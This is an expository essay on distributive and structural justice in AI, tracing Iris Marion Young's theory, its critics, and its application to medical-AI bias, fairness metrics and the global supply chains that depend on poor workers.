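# Distributive justice in AI: are its benefits and burdens unjustly shared with the global poor?

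## What does it mean to call the spread of AI's benefits and burdens unjust?

Distributive justice is the part of ethics about how people ought to share benefits and burdens. Most philosophical work on it has focused on single societies and familiar matters such as income, taxes and schooling. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same issue between countries. Its breakthroughs come from a few places, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh observe in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), yet they depend on miners, teachers, taxpayers and infrastructure workers in many others. Critics argue that the gains go mainly to countries, firms and people who already had the most, and that much of the burden falls on the global poor, meaning people in or near extreme poverty in any country. Optimists see AI as a remedy. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes it as "a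 rare path to greater prosperity" for developing economies.

One influential way to state the critics' complaint comes from the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used the term structural injustice for the wrong that exists when ordinary social processes threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while giving others power or wide opportunities. Applying that definition to AI requires first defining several plainer terms.

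### Benefits, burdens and baselines

For most of history, people stayed in the economic position they were born into and believed that nature or a god determined how wealth was distributed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, people began to debate distributive justice only when they realised that governments could change who got what.

A benefit is anything that improves a person's life or widens what she can do with it, such as income, health, knowledge or a say in decisions. A burden is a cost, a risk or a harm. Philosophers disagree about which benefits matter for justice. Vallentyne's *Distributive Justice* lists wellbeing, resources, social status, freedom and capabilities (what a person is effectively able to do and be) among the candidates. The choice matters in practice. A free chatbot is a resource for anyone who has a phone and a connection,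 but it may add very little to the capabilities of someone who cannot read. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly count as a material benefit only what a person is in a position to experience, which excludes opportunities she cannot use in practice. They also count indirect benefits. If AI helps a district nurse catch a villager's tuberculosis early, the villager benefits even if she has never used a computer.

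Whether something counts as a gain or a loss also depends on the baseline, the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a woman labels photographs for an AI company at a higher wage than any other job in her town offers. She gains relative to her next-best job but loses relative to what she could earn if the company passed on more of what its client pays. Both comparisons can be accurate, so people who agree on every fact about her pay may still disagree about whether the company has treated her well.

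### Bad outcomes, misfortunes and injustices

People often call an outcome unjust when they mean only that it is bad. Three invented cases help to pull the judgments apart.

An engineer on a good salary invests his spare savings in AI chip makers, understanding the risk, and loses half the money. That is a bad outcome, but few people would say anyone owes him compensation. Vallentyne describes theories on which justice concerns only brute luck, roughly whatever a person could neither foresee nor deliberately influence, and people bear the results of gambles they chose.

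A maize farmer subscribes to an AI service that sends pest warnings by text message. On the night a warning goes out, lightning destroys the only phone mast in her district, so the warning never reaches her and she loses the crop. This is a misfortune, because she was not careless and, on these facts, neither was anyone else.

In a neighbouring district the mast works, but the government has granted one company exclusive use of the public weather records on which pest warnings depend. The company charges a price that large estates can pay but smallholders cannot. A smallholder there loses the same crop to the same pest. Her loss may be unjust, because people made the rule that kept the warning from her and could change it.

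In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) distinguished injustice from misfortune in much the same way. Her example was a tenant who could not find a decent flat she could afford. Young argued that the shortage was unlike a lightning strike because anyone could have predicted it from the normal working of property markets, planning and finance. She called it an injustice because it was "socially caused".

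A loss can have social causes without being unjust, though. A share market is as much a social institution as a housing market, yet the engineer has no complaint. Unlike the smallholder, he chose the gamble when he had other options, and he can live decently without the money. Any claim of injustice therefore needs a view about which socially caused losses are wrong.

The boundary between injustice and misfortune is also open to dispute. Luck egalitarian philosophers such as Ronald Dworkin and Richard Arneson hold that society owes something to people who are badly off through no fault of their own. On their view, even the farmer with the ruined mast may have a claim of justice. Young acknowledged the disagreement and said she had no space in her lecture to defend her distinction.

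It also matters who decides whether something is a misfortune or an injustice. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a summary of the political theorist Judith Shklar's book on injustice, attributes to her the view that people who cause suffering have blind spots and tend to see what they caused or could have prevented as unavoidable. Partly for that reason, Shklar (1990), in *The Faces of Injustice*, wanted political decisions to give the victim's voice its full weight. Her warning applies to the lightning case. If the regulator had let the phone company skip surge protection in poor districts, the farmer's bad luck would begin to look like the result of somebody's decision. Young added that when nobody can trace an outcome to one culprit, people are inclined to treat it as misfortune and accept it.

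Technology can also shift the boundary between misfortune and injustice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Before the forceps existed, a death in obstructed labour was usually a misfortune, but afterwards some of those deaths resulted from a commercial choice. Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers use its patent for the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin in 1959, without paying royalties. Both cases are simpler than AI because each involves a single invention with an identifiable owner, whereas thousands of firms, governments and customers shape who benefits from AI.

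### The basic structure

The smallholder's prospects depend heavily on rules she never chose. The American philosopher John Rawls made such rules the main subject of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called a society's main institutions its basic structure. They include the constitution, property law, the organisation of markets and the family, and together they settle people's rights and life chances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that he treated fair shares as a matter for these background institutions. Even when two people bargain honestly over a wage, for example, what each can hold out for depends on property law, schooling and the other jobs available, none of which their bargain can put right. In a passage that Peking University reproduces on its website, Rawls applied the words "just" and "unjust" to the way institutions deal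 with natural facts, such as talent or the position someone is born into, and not to the facts themselves. By this reasoning, the law on who may sell cobalt can be fair or unfair, but the presence of a deposit under one country and not another is neither.

Young built on this idea by adding the basic kinds of position in the division of labour to Rawls's list. It is harder to say whether the idea works across borders, because Rawls developed his principles of domestic justice for a single society. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh side with philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Simon Caney, who extend principles of justice to the world economy. They give three grounds: countries cooperate on a large scale through trade and finance, treaties and sanctions enforce the rules, and the results shape the lives of people who never agreed to them. Someone who rejects that extension can still think global poverty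 is terrible and accept duties to relieve it, without calling the world economy unjust in Rawls's sense.

### Owning AI, making it and living with it

AI reaches people through three roles, and a complaint about one of them may have no force against another.

Owners include shareholders, founders and the firms that hold the models, chips and data centres. They receive profits and any rise in the value of their assets. They also set prices and terms of access, which gives them power beyond their financial gains. Their typical burden is the risk of losing their investment.

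The people who make AI include research scientists, builders of data centres, miners who dig the minerals for chips, and data workers, who are paid to label, rate and moderate the material that companies use to train or check AI systems. Making AI brings wages, skills and some tax revenue, but it can also involve low or insecure pay, injury and exposure to disturbing material. Some of the burdens fall on people who have no job making AI, such as those who live near a mine that pollutes a river.

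People who use AI or compete with it fill the remaining role. A user may get cheap translation, teaching or medical advice, along with errors and reliance on a distant supplier. A competitor sells work that AI can now do, and may lose income without having made any decision about the technology. The same person is often both a user and a competitor. A freelance translator who finishes twice as many pages with AI will earn less if the price per page falls by more than half.

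A country can do well in one role and badly in another. The World Bank's economists argue that developing countries can benefit from AI without building the largest models, though they need to adapt it to local languages and institutions. Their argument is about using AI. A country that uses foreign systems profitably may still have no say over their price or design, and the World Bank lists dependence on a single supplier among the dangers to avoid.

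### Poor people and poor countries

The World Bank sets the extreme poverty line at $3.00 per person per day, adjusted for price differences between countries. People below it tend to go without basics such as adequate food and shelter, as Mahler (2026) explains in *Extreme Poverty*. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts 811 million people below the line in 2026, about one person in ten. About 2.9 billion more live above it but on less than $8.30 a day, and a single shock could push most of them back into extreme poverty.

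The World Bank estimates that around 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, and it credits the fall since then largely to growth in East and South Asia. But the global rate has not moved since 2019. This standstill began before the chatbot boom of the early 2020s, so the boom cannot have started it, and Mahler points to conflict and weak governance in many of the countries where poverty is rising. The flat global rate also does not show whether AI has since helped or hurt, because other forces may have hidden its effect. The poverty count is an estimate, since the figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections and household surveys are sparse in many of the poorest economies.

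Many of these people live outside the poorest countries. The share of the extreme poor living in low-income countries rose from 23 per cent in 2013 to 44 per cent in 2023, according to the World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade*, but more than half still lived in richer countries. More than a third of the extreme poor now live in economies with high inequality, which the World Bank defines as a score above 40 on the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 100 means that one person has all of it.

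Inequality between countries and inequality within them can therefore move in opposite directions. In an imaginary poor country of ten people, nine live on $2 a day and one lives on $22, so the average is $4. The average in a rich country is $40, ten times as much. Suppose AI raises the rich country's average by a tenth, to $44, and raises the income of the one prosperous person in the poor country from $22 to $34. The poor country's average rises by 30 per cent, to $5.20, and the ratio between the two averages narrows from 10 to about 8.5. AI has then helped the poor country to catch up without helping its nine poor people, who still live on $2 a day.

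Conversely, the gap between the countries can widen while the poorest people gain. Suppose AI raises the rich country's average by a fifth, to $48, while a phone-based farming service lifts each of the nine from $2 to $2.50 and leaves their prosperous neighbour's income unchanged. The poor country's average is now $4.45, and the ratio between the averages has risen to almost 11, even though the country's poorest people have a quarter more to live on. Anyone who reads that AI is widening or narrowing "global inequality" has to find out which of these gaps the author measured.

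Internet access is unequal both between and within countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 and that 2 billion remain offline. The share online is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones (ITU 2026). Worldwide, 82 per cent of urban residents are online, compared with 63 per cent of rural residents. The ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) shows that this difference is very small in rich countries but large in poor ones. Nearly three-quarters of the extreme poor live in rural areas, according to the World Bank's *Poverty and Inequality Update Fall 2025* (2025), so a poor country's national average probably overstates the share of its poorest people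 who can get online.

Lack of signal explains only a small part of this. About 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so most people who are offline could connect if other obstacles were removed. One obstacle is cost. In the countries that the United Nations classes as least developed, the median price of a basic mobile data package is 6.1 per cent of average income, compared with a widely used affordability target of 2 per cent. The share is higher for people who earn less than the average. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. Fast networks are also much scarcer than basic ones. 5G covers 86 per cent of people in high-income countries but only 4 per cent in low-income countries.

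### From facts to a verdict

Deciding whether anyone has suffered an injustice requires a value judgment as well as these numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a central bank considering whether to raise interest rates. An economist can estimate how far the rise would reduce inflation and how many jobs would be lost, but to recommend a decision, the economist must also judge how much each of those effects matters. Likewise, a government with a forecast that AI will make medical advice cheaper for millions of people and put thousands of call-centre staff out of work would still have to judge whether the benefit justifies the job losses.

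Different standards of justice can lead to opposite judgments about the same distribution. Vallentyne imagines two people who are each owed 90 units of some benefit. If only equality mattered, it would be better for both to get nothing than for one to get 89 and the other 90. Hardly anyone accepts that as an account of what people owe one another, so evidence that AI's gains are unequal cannot prove injustice on its own. Disagreement about standards doesn't make the existing arrangement neutral either, because a government that leaves its rules unchanged has also chosen a distribution. The dispute over AI and the global poor is therefore about both who gains and loses and which standard should determine whether that is unjust.

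## What did Iris Marion Young mean by structural injustice?

Iris Marion Young worked on structural injustice from her 1990 book on oppression until her death in 2006, when she was still writing *Responsibility for Justice*. The book was published in 2011, and its central story comes from her 2003 lecture. Risse (2011) noticed in a review that the book mentions the financial collapse of 2008, so somebody must have added to the text after her death.

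### Sandy's search for a flat

Young invented Sandy, a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban American shopping mall. A developer buys the run-down city building where she rents and plans to convert it into condominiums. Sandy already thinks her rent is too high, and she spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she takes the chance to look for somewhere closer to work.

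Most homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few flats there are very expensive. The suburban flats in Sandy's price range are mostly on the far side of the city. In the city itself she finds few decent, affordable flats in areas where her children would be safe. The bus journey would be long in any case, so she decides to put some of her rent money towards a car. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, with the eviction date close, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from the mall. Her children will have the bedroom, and she will sleep on a folding bed in the living room. Then the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, but she has spent her savings on the car's down payment. Other landlords usually want the same deposit, so she now faces homelessness.

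Nobody in the story behaves badly. The agent who helps Sandy search goes out of his way for her, and Sandy has a steady job and looks after her children. Young thought it wrong to put Sandy's trouble down to bad luck or to look for a culprit. The shortage of cheap housing results from the normal conduct of renters, home buyers, mortgage lenders, brokers, developers, regulators and transport planners. A well-off person who buys a renovated flat in the city centre may know that such purchases help to push out poorer tenants, but no one can show that this purchase made Sandy's landlord sell.

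In her 2011 book, Young argued against the American writers Charles Murray and Lawrence Mead, who explained much poverty by the choices of the poor. A sceptic might likewise say that Sandy could have trained for a better job before having children. According to *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay on the book, Young accepted that Sandy's past choices had contributed to her trouble but thought them "not very relevant to the judgment of injustice". She cared about whether anyone should have to be in so vulnerable a position. If Sandy had become a nurse, she might have escaped it, but the mall would still need a sales clerk and the area would have just as few cheap flats.

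Risse agrees with Young that personal choices and social structures both affect who is poor. But he doubts that this settles much about policy, because Young and her opponents would still disagree about why people stay poor, which programmes help them and how much help justice requires.

### What a structure consists of

Young thought social structures exist only in what people do, and she warned against picturing them as objects that surround people and block their way. She built her concept of social structure from four elements.

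Young took the idea of social positions from the sociologist Peter Blau. Sandy is a tenant, and that position exists only in relation to others, such as the owner of an apartment complex or the head of a zoning board. Those people face constraints too, but they have more options than she does, and their decisions affect her more than hers affect them.

Young took from another sociologist, Anthony Giddens, the idea that structures consist of rules and resources that people reproduce by using them. The rules include habits and expectations as well as laws. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because many Americans regard them as more comfortable than city centres. When enough families act on that belief, better schools and shops follow them, while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money. The belief then becomes truer, and suburban rents rise beyond what Sandy can pay.

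Past actions also leave physical results. Planners chose the routes of motorways and rail lines decades ago, and those routes still determine which homes are within reach of which jobs. Young borrowed this point from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who called such inherited conditions the "practico-inert".

The last element is unintended consequences. Young observed that presumably nobody wants tenants to cut back on food and dental care to pay the rent, yet many people's separate decisions have that effect. The effect then becomes part of the circumstances in which everyone makes their next decision, which is one reason structures are hard to change.

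Young said she was building on Rawls's idea of the basic structure, but she thought he had misunderstood what a structure is. He treated it as one part of society, made up of its main institutions. She held that structures "become visible in a certain way of looking at the whole society" (quoted in Godoy 2013, *Reconceiving Responsibility*), one that shows patterns in how people's positions relate to one another. Risse says he cannot see which of her concerns Rawls's theory would fail to cover. He argues that Rawls's principles could in principle be used to assess the supply of housing as well.

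### The definition

In the 2003 lecture, Young defined structural injustices as harms that come to people through processes in which many others take part. That definition covers only the people who lose, but she added those who gain in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), a shortened version of an essay published in full in 2006. She wrote that structural injustice exists when, as a combined effect of actions within institutions, "large categories of persons" face a systematic threat of being dominated or of being deprived of what they need to develop and use their abilities. The same actions enable others to dominate or to have abundant resources. In the 2011 book, she replaced abundant resources with a wide range of opportunities.

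Young used the phrase "combined effect" to distinguish structural injustice from wrongs with a clear perpetrator, such as a robbery or a government's deliberate repression of its citizens. In a structural injustice, most participants pursue their own goals within accepted rules.

"Large categories of persons" are people who share a social position, such as tenants with little money. If only one tenant cannot find a flat, the cause may be bad luck rather than structural injustice. In 1990 Young had written mainly about social groups such as women or Black Americans, whose members share a sense of identity. Tenants with little money need not share a sense of identity, so her later definition applies to more people.

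The word "threat" is important because Sandy isn't homeless when the story ends. Even if a friend lent her the deposit, on Young's view she would still have suffered an injustice, because a person with her job and income should not have to depend on a friend's loan. The threat is systematic if institutions keep producing it when they work normally.

People can suffer structural injustice through either domination or deprivation alone. A well-paid worker can suffer domination if her employer may change her hours or dismiss her at will and she has no say. Deprivation means lacking what one needs to develop and use one's abilities, not merely having less than other people.

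The rest of the definition requires that the same processes that threaten some people also enable others. A banking crisis that wiped out the savings of everyone in a region, rich and poor, would not fit the definition if the social processes that caused it gave no one else power or resources. Nor would an industry that made its founders rich while everyone else remained secure and free. Young did not say that the winners' gains must be taken from the losers, or that the winners must have wanted anyone to lose.

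Young did not specify how large a category of people must be, or how serious a threat it must face. She also pointed out that every structure constrains some actions and enables others, so constraint alone cannot be the injustice. The injustice lies in how a structure constrains people and how that affects their opportunities. She described unjust arrangements as failing to offer fair terms of cooperation, and deciding whether terms are fair requires a further moral judgment. Jonathan Wolff makes the need for this judgment explicit in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), where he separates structural harm, which may be merely unfortunate, from structural injustice, which requires an identifiable reason for thinking the harm unjust.

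### The clothing supply chain

Young's main global example was the sweatshop. She held that duties of justice arise wherever people's actions are closely connected, even across borders, and the clothing trade connects shoppers in rich countries with some of the world's poorest workers. In the sweatshops she described as typical, most workers were female, and many were only 13 or 14. In busy seasons they worked 10 to 16 hours a day, sometimes through the night, in hot factories with blocked exits. Those who tried to organise a union risked dismissal, beatings and even death.

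To show why blame is hard to assign, Young used research by the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman to trace one clothing supply chain from the shop to the workers. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought finished clothes from a US importer. The importer passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines, which hired a local contractor. The contractor organised several smaller factories, which gave some of the sewing to people working at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The workers' wages often came to less than 6 per cent of the retail price.

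Everyone in the supply chain can blame somebody else. A factory owner may say that he is close to bankruptcy and that a rival will take the order if he raises wages. His government may say that it needs the jobs and has to compete with other poor countries by offering low taxes and light regulation, which international experts sometimes recommend. The retailer often has no legal responsibility for factories it does not own, and the shopper has never heard of them. Young did not accept all these excuses. She wanted courts to punish managers who break labour law, and she blamed states that fail to enforce it. But she thought that punishing individuals would leave the pressures on the next factory unchanged, and she wrote that for every factory that closes, two more are likely to open somewhere else.

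Defenders of such factories reply that the workers would be worse off without them. Young agreed that wages should vary with the local cost of living, and that many sweatshop workers may live better than they would in the countryside they had left. But she pointed out that many employers paid far less than the legal minimum, and some withheld even that from workers who had no contract to enforce. She also accepted that, under normal market conditions, higher wages for some might lead others to lose their jobs. But she argued that where normal wages are too low to live on, this is a reason to reject those conditions.

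Young's argument depends on what sweatshop work is compared with. If a woman earns twice as much sewing shirts as she did on her family's plot, the factory is a gain compared with farming. But Young counted the processes that deprive peasants of an independent livelihood among the background conditions of sweatshops, because they leave many people competing for each bad job. If such a process had made the family's plot unprofitable, the woman's alternative to the factory would itself be part of what Young was criticising. A better wage also does not remove domination, because the manager can still keep her at the machine all night.

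This reply is stronger as a judgment of the arrangement than as a guide to changing it. Young did not show that higher wages would leave the workers better off overall, which is an empirical question. Godoy cites as a warning a 1990s ban on child labour, backed by the International Labour Organization, that left many children without an income overnight. Some turned to sex work or more dangerous workplaces.

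### Oppression and the limits of distribution

Young's interest in domination goes back to *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (2011, first published in 1990), which objected to treating social justice as a matter of distribution alone. Two clothing factories might pay the same wages, but in one a committee elected by the workers must approve overtime, while in the other the manager decides. Comparing incomes would not reveal this difference, but on Young's view the second factory may be unjust in a way that the first is not. She thought a theory of justice must also examine who makes decisions, how a society divides work and whose culture it treats as normal.

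Young used the word oppression for constraints that stop people from developing and using their abilities or expressing their needs and thoughts. In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), a reprinted chapter of the 1990 book, she argued that well-meaning people can oppress a group just by doing their jobs and following unquestioned norms, although the word usually suggests a tyrant. She added that for every oppressed group, another group is privileged in relation to it, and that those who benefit have an interest in keeping things as they are.

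Three of Young's five forms of oppression concern work. Exploitation is the steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to another. Her examples include factory workers whose labour produces their employer's profit, and women whose unpaid care frees men for other activities. Marginalisation happens to people whom the labour system cannot or will not use, such as many old and disabled people and those who never find a first job. Young thought it perhaps the most dangerous form, because it can lead to severe poverty and even extermination. She did not think money alone would cure it, since a person with enough to live on may still feel useless and lack recognition. Powerless people take orders but rarely give them, and they have little chance to use judgment or develop skills at work.

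The other two forms of oppression are cultural imperialism and violence. In a summary of the chapter, Oxford University Press describes cultural imperialism as a dominant group treating its own experience as normal and other people's as deviant or inferior. Violence becomes a form of oppression when members of a group face it systematically and society tolerates it. A group that suffers any one of the five forms counts as oppressed.

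Young still judged distributions. She wrote that each form of oppression may involve or cause distributive injustice, and she called the poverty that marginalisation produces "certainly unjust, especially in a society where others have plenty". Her later definition also depends partly on distribution, because deprivation and abundant resources are facts about who has what. But she rejected stopping there, and treated an unequal distribution as a reason to examine the process behind it. A government could tax factory owners and give the money to their workers, but if nothing else changed, the next year's production would recreate the same gap.

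Distributive theorists who think freedom, status and capabilities should be shared fairly can also object to the manager's power over overtime, so their dispute with Young is narrower than it first appears. Young replied that decision-making, the division of labour and culture are hard to describe as shares.

### Hayek's objection

The economist Friedrich Hayek would have rejected Young's verdict on Sandy's case. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he argued that only deliberate conduct can be just or unjust. On this view, a landlord who breaks a lease acts unjustly, but the general pattern of rents is neither just nor unjust because nobody chose it. Hayek admitted that people would often call the market's distribution very unjust if someone had chosen it, but he argued that no one had, because its results are "neither intended nor foreseen" (quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice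 84*). Levy's *Social Injustice and Spontaneous Orders* explains that Hayek thought people who call such results unjust are imagining a culprit.

One answer is that people can often foresee what they don't intend. No one could have known that Sandy in particular would lose her home, but Young thought it predictable that many tenants like her would. Once lawmakers know this, they are making a decision if they leave the rules alone. In *Hayek's Appreciative Theory and Social Justice*, Cowen (2020) reports a similar argument from the philosopher Adam Swift, that citizens share responsibility for what their political decisions permit as well as for what they produce. Even the Mercatus Center's *Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2023) accepts that a thorough version of Hayek's critique must deal with rules that predictably favour some groups over others.

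Levy is more sympathetic to Hayek. He agrees that justice begins with rules of conduct, such as paying debts and keeping contracts, and thinks many philosophers forget this. But he argues that Hayek was wrong to confine justice to such rules. Hayek himself explained how people who follow simple rules can produce large patterns that no one planned, and Levy thinks understanding this makes it harder to exempt those patterns from judgments of justice.

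Young partly agreed with Hayek, since she too denied that Sandy's trouble had a culprit. But she argued that an outcome can be unjust even if no one is to blame for it, and that everyone who contributes to it shares a responsibility to change it. This leaves what Estlund (2020) calls "the culprit problem", which is how something can be wrong without anyone having done wrong. According to *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory* (Bulgan and Gentile, 2024), Estlund's later work compares structural harms to natural disasters and questions whether resentment makes sense without a wrongdoer. He keeps the concept of structural injustice but urges care in calling such harms "wrong" rather than "bad".

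### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

The political theorist Maeve McKeown thinks Young was too lenient towards powerful people. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's book, she rejects Young's claim that structures exist only in action. A landlord can evict a tenant because property law, the courts and the police back him, and he has that power before he and the tenant have met. His position also gives him an interest in keeping rents high. McKeown therefore divides structural injustice into three types, according to what powerful agents could foresee, what they could change and what they want.

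| Type | What powerful agents foresee or intend | Could anyone put it right? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | They neither foresee nor intend the harm | No existing agent could; the whole system would have to change | Possibly climate change |
| Avoidable | They could foresee the harm but may not intend it | Yes, but those who could fail to act | Lack of affordable housing |
| Deliberate | They keep the injustice going because they benefit | Yes, but those who could choose not to | Sweatshops |

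McKeown classes Sandy's case as avoidable because governments know about the housing shortage and could reduce it. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond's finding that about 90 per cent of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers, while about 90 per cent of tenants do not. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. *State Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) likewise objects that Young overlooked the law's role in Sandy's story and gave up too soon on tracing responsibility for it.

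McKeown argues that sweatshops are deliberate because clothing multinationals lobby governments and write themselves weak codes of conduct to keep labour cheap. She doubts that any case is purely structural. Even climate change is only a possible example, since states and companies could do much more to limit it and some have prolonged the use of fossil fuels for profit.

In a commentary that Bulgan and Gentile summarise, Rossella De Bernardi asks whether an injustice is still structural if identifiable agents sustain it on purpose and could end it. McKeown's analysis of power partly answers this question. A clothing company's power over the people who sew for it depends on governments, courts, banks and customers going along with it, so replacing the company's directors would not by itself free the workers from that power.

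## How have philosophers applied Young's account to AI?

A few writers on algorithms had quoted Young before 2022, but that year several authors built whole arguments on her account. They were responding to researchers in algorithmic fairness, who mostly treat bias as a fault that engineers can measure and correct in a computer system.

### Medical AI and unequal health

In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) argued that AI bias depends on more than the algorithm. They define it as occurring when AI systems interact with other social factors in ways that worsen existing inequalities, exposing some groups to undeserved burdens and giving others unearned benefits. A system that works equally well on every patient can therefore still contribute to injustice, for example if only wealthy hospitals can buy it.

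Lin and Chen's main case is medical AI. One of their examples is software that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Somebody has to choose which disease to detect, collect photographs that doctors have graded, train and test the algorithm, and bring it into clinics. Lin and Chen argue that existing inequalities can affect each step.

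Which diseases developers work on depends on funding and data. Lin and Chen cite the "10/90 gap", a claim that less than 10 per cent of the world's health research funding goes to diseases that afflict more than 90 per cent of its people. Rich countries have similar gaps within them. In the United States, cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. Developers also need digital health records, which are easier to find in rich countries. So a team that cares equally about all patients may still work on a rich country's disease.

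The data can then favour the same people. Most of the medical data behind AI systems came from California, Massachusetts and New York, according to a 2020 study that Lin and Chen cite. One of the largest collections of skin cancer images disproportionately shows light-skinned patients, so systems trained on it work better for them.

Their clearest example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers used the cost of a patient's treatment to estimate how ill the patient was. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, and one has received $10,000 of treatment while the other, who lives far from a hospital, has received $6,000. Even an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will give the second person a lower score, and she may miss the extra care.

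Lin and Chen's argument about how clinics use AI is more speculative. They suggest that well-funded hospitals will use it to assist doctors, while places with few doctors may have to rely on its diagnoses even when it performs badly. That would be a worse service than the rich hospital's, but it might still be better than no diagnosis. Whether the poorer patients have lost anything depends on which of these two alternatives their care is compared with.

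### A fair loan in an unfair city

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) criticised fairness metrics, which are mathematical tests of whether an algorithm treats groups alike. The best-known dispute about them concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk about twice as often as white ones. Defenders of the program replied that any given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Kasirzadeh pointed out that both sides were arguing about distribution, since one wanted to equalise errors and the other wanted to equalise what the scores meant.

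To show what such metrics miss, Kasirzadeh invented Mandy, a low-paid single mother whose story resembles Sandy's. A large technology company has driven up housing costs in Mandy's city. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent, and she applies for a bank loan that an algorithm allocates with the company's help. Under public pressure, the company makes the algorithm satisfy a metric of equal opportunity. Mandy receives the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has "operationalized social justice". But she still cannot afford the rents, and Kasirzadeh expects her to end up deeper in debt.

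The example shows that a fair algorithm can leave an unfair housing market unchanged. It is a weaker objection to distributive theories of justice in general, because their defenders can reply that the company examined the distribution of loans when it should have examined the distribution of housing and wealth. Kasirzadeh's view is compatible with this reply, since she regards distributive and structural justice as complements. Her stronger point is about causes, because any help for tenants will have to be repeated as long as the company keeps driving up rents.

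Mandy's story also differs from Sandy's because it has one dominant contributor. Kasirzadeh agrees with Young that this kind of injustice need not have a culprit, but she traces Mandy's trouble mainly to the company. McKeown's questions about what powerful agents could foresee and change therefore suit this case better than Young's account of many small contributions.

### Separating the explanation from the judgment

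Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, divide the concept of structural injustice into a structural explanation of how an outcome came about and a theory of justice for judging whether it is wrong. They use the hospital algorithm as an example. American spending on Black patients may be lower because doctors make unconscious assumptions, because many Black patients live further from hospitals, or because they trust the medical system less. Social scientists can test each explanation without taking a view on justice. Himmelreich and Lim base their judgment that the result is unjust on the idea that people who hold power must be able to justify it to those who live under it.

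They also give reasons to prefer this method to the simpler one of counting AI's harms and benefits. A count of harms to individuals can miss harms to groups. Advertisements that present Black neighbourhoods in New York as dangerous and exotic may hurt no particular resident, and may even help a Black owner rent out his flat, but they can reinforce a stereotype about everyone there. Small disadvantages can also add up, although each looks trivial on its own.

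A person can also benefit from something and still have a complaint about it. Himmelreich and Lim imagine an employer who secretly uses AI to track workers' diet and exercise, then serves them healthier lunches. The workers benefit, but the employer never asked for their consent.

Their remaining objection is to judging AI by the sum of its benefits and harms. They borrow a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmission room. Sparing him an hour of terrible pain would mean interrupting a football match that millions of people are watching. A simple sum of pleasure and pain might favour leaving him there, which most people would find monstrous. In such a sum, slightly better chatbots for a billion users might likewise outweigh severe distress among a few thousand data workers.

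This is a good objection to simply adding up gains and losses, but not to counting who gains and who loses. A theory of justice also needs a way to weigh the small gains of many people against the large losses of a few. Applying Young's own definition requires finding out whom a process deprives and whom it enables.

### From biased decisions to global shares

In most of these examples, an algorithm makes or informs a decision about a patient, a defendant or a borrower in a rich country. Himmelreich and Lim concentrate on race and gender and take their cases mainly from North America, though they expect them to "easily travel to other contexts". Their method of looking for an explanation and then making a judgment can be used anywhere, but studying how AI's benefits and burdens are distributed globally requires looking at different groups, processes and evidence.

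The groups must now include data workers, miners, smallholders and call-centre staff, as well as the races or genders of one society. These people may share a position in the world economy without sharing a language or identity.

A labeller may earn too little because a client can move the contract to a cheaper country, and this harm need not involve any algorithmic decision, biased or otherwise. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of Europe, Africa and Latin America, found that AI supply chains follow the pattern of outsourcing in textiles and consumer electronics. Young's work on sweatshops is therefore closely relevant. According to Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, a report of one of her talks, she linked sweatshops to zones where governments relax labour standards to attract exports, partly because they need foreign currency to repay debts. An account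 of AI's global effects also has to cover trade, debt and contracts as well as software.

*Where does AI come from?* adds that workers in the countries where AI companies are based have better-paid tasks and other jobs to fall back on. Two people may therefore label the same images for the same pay, while only the one without other options faces domination, because she has to accept the client's terms.

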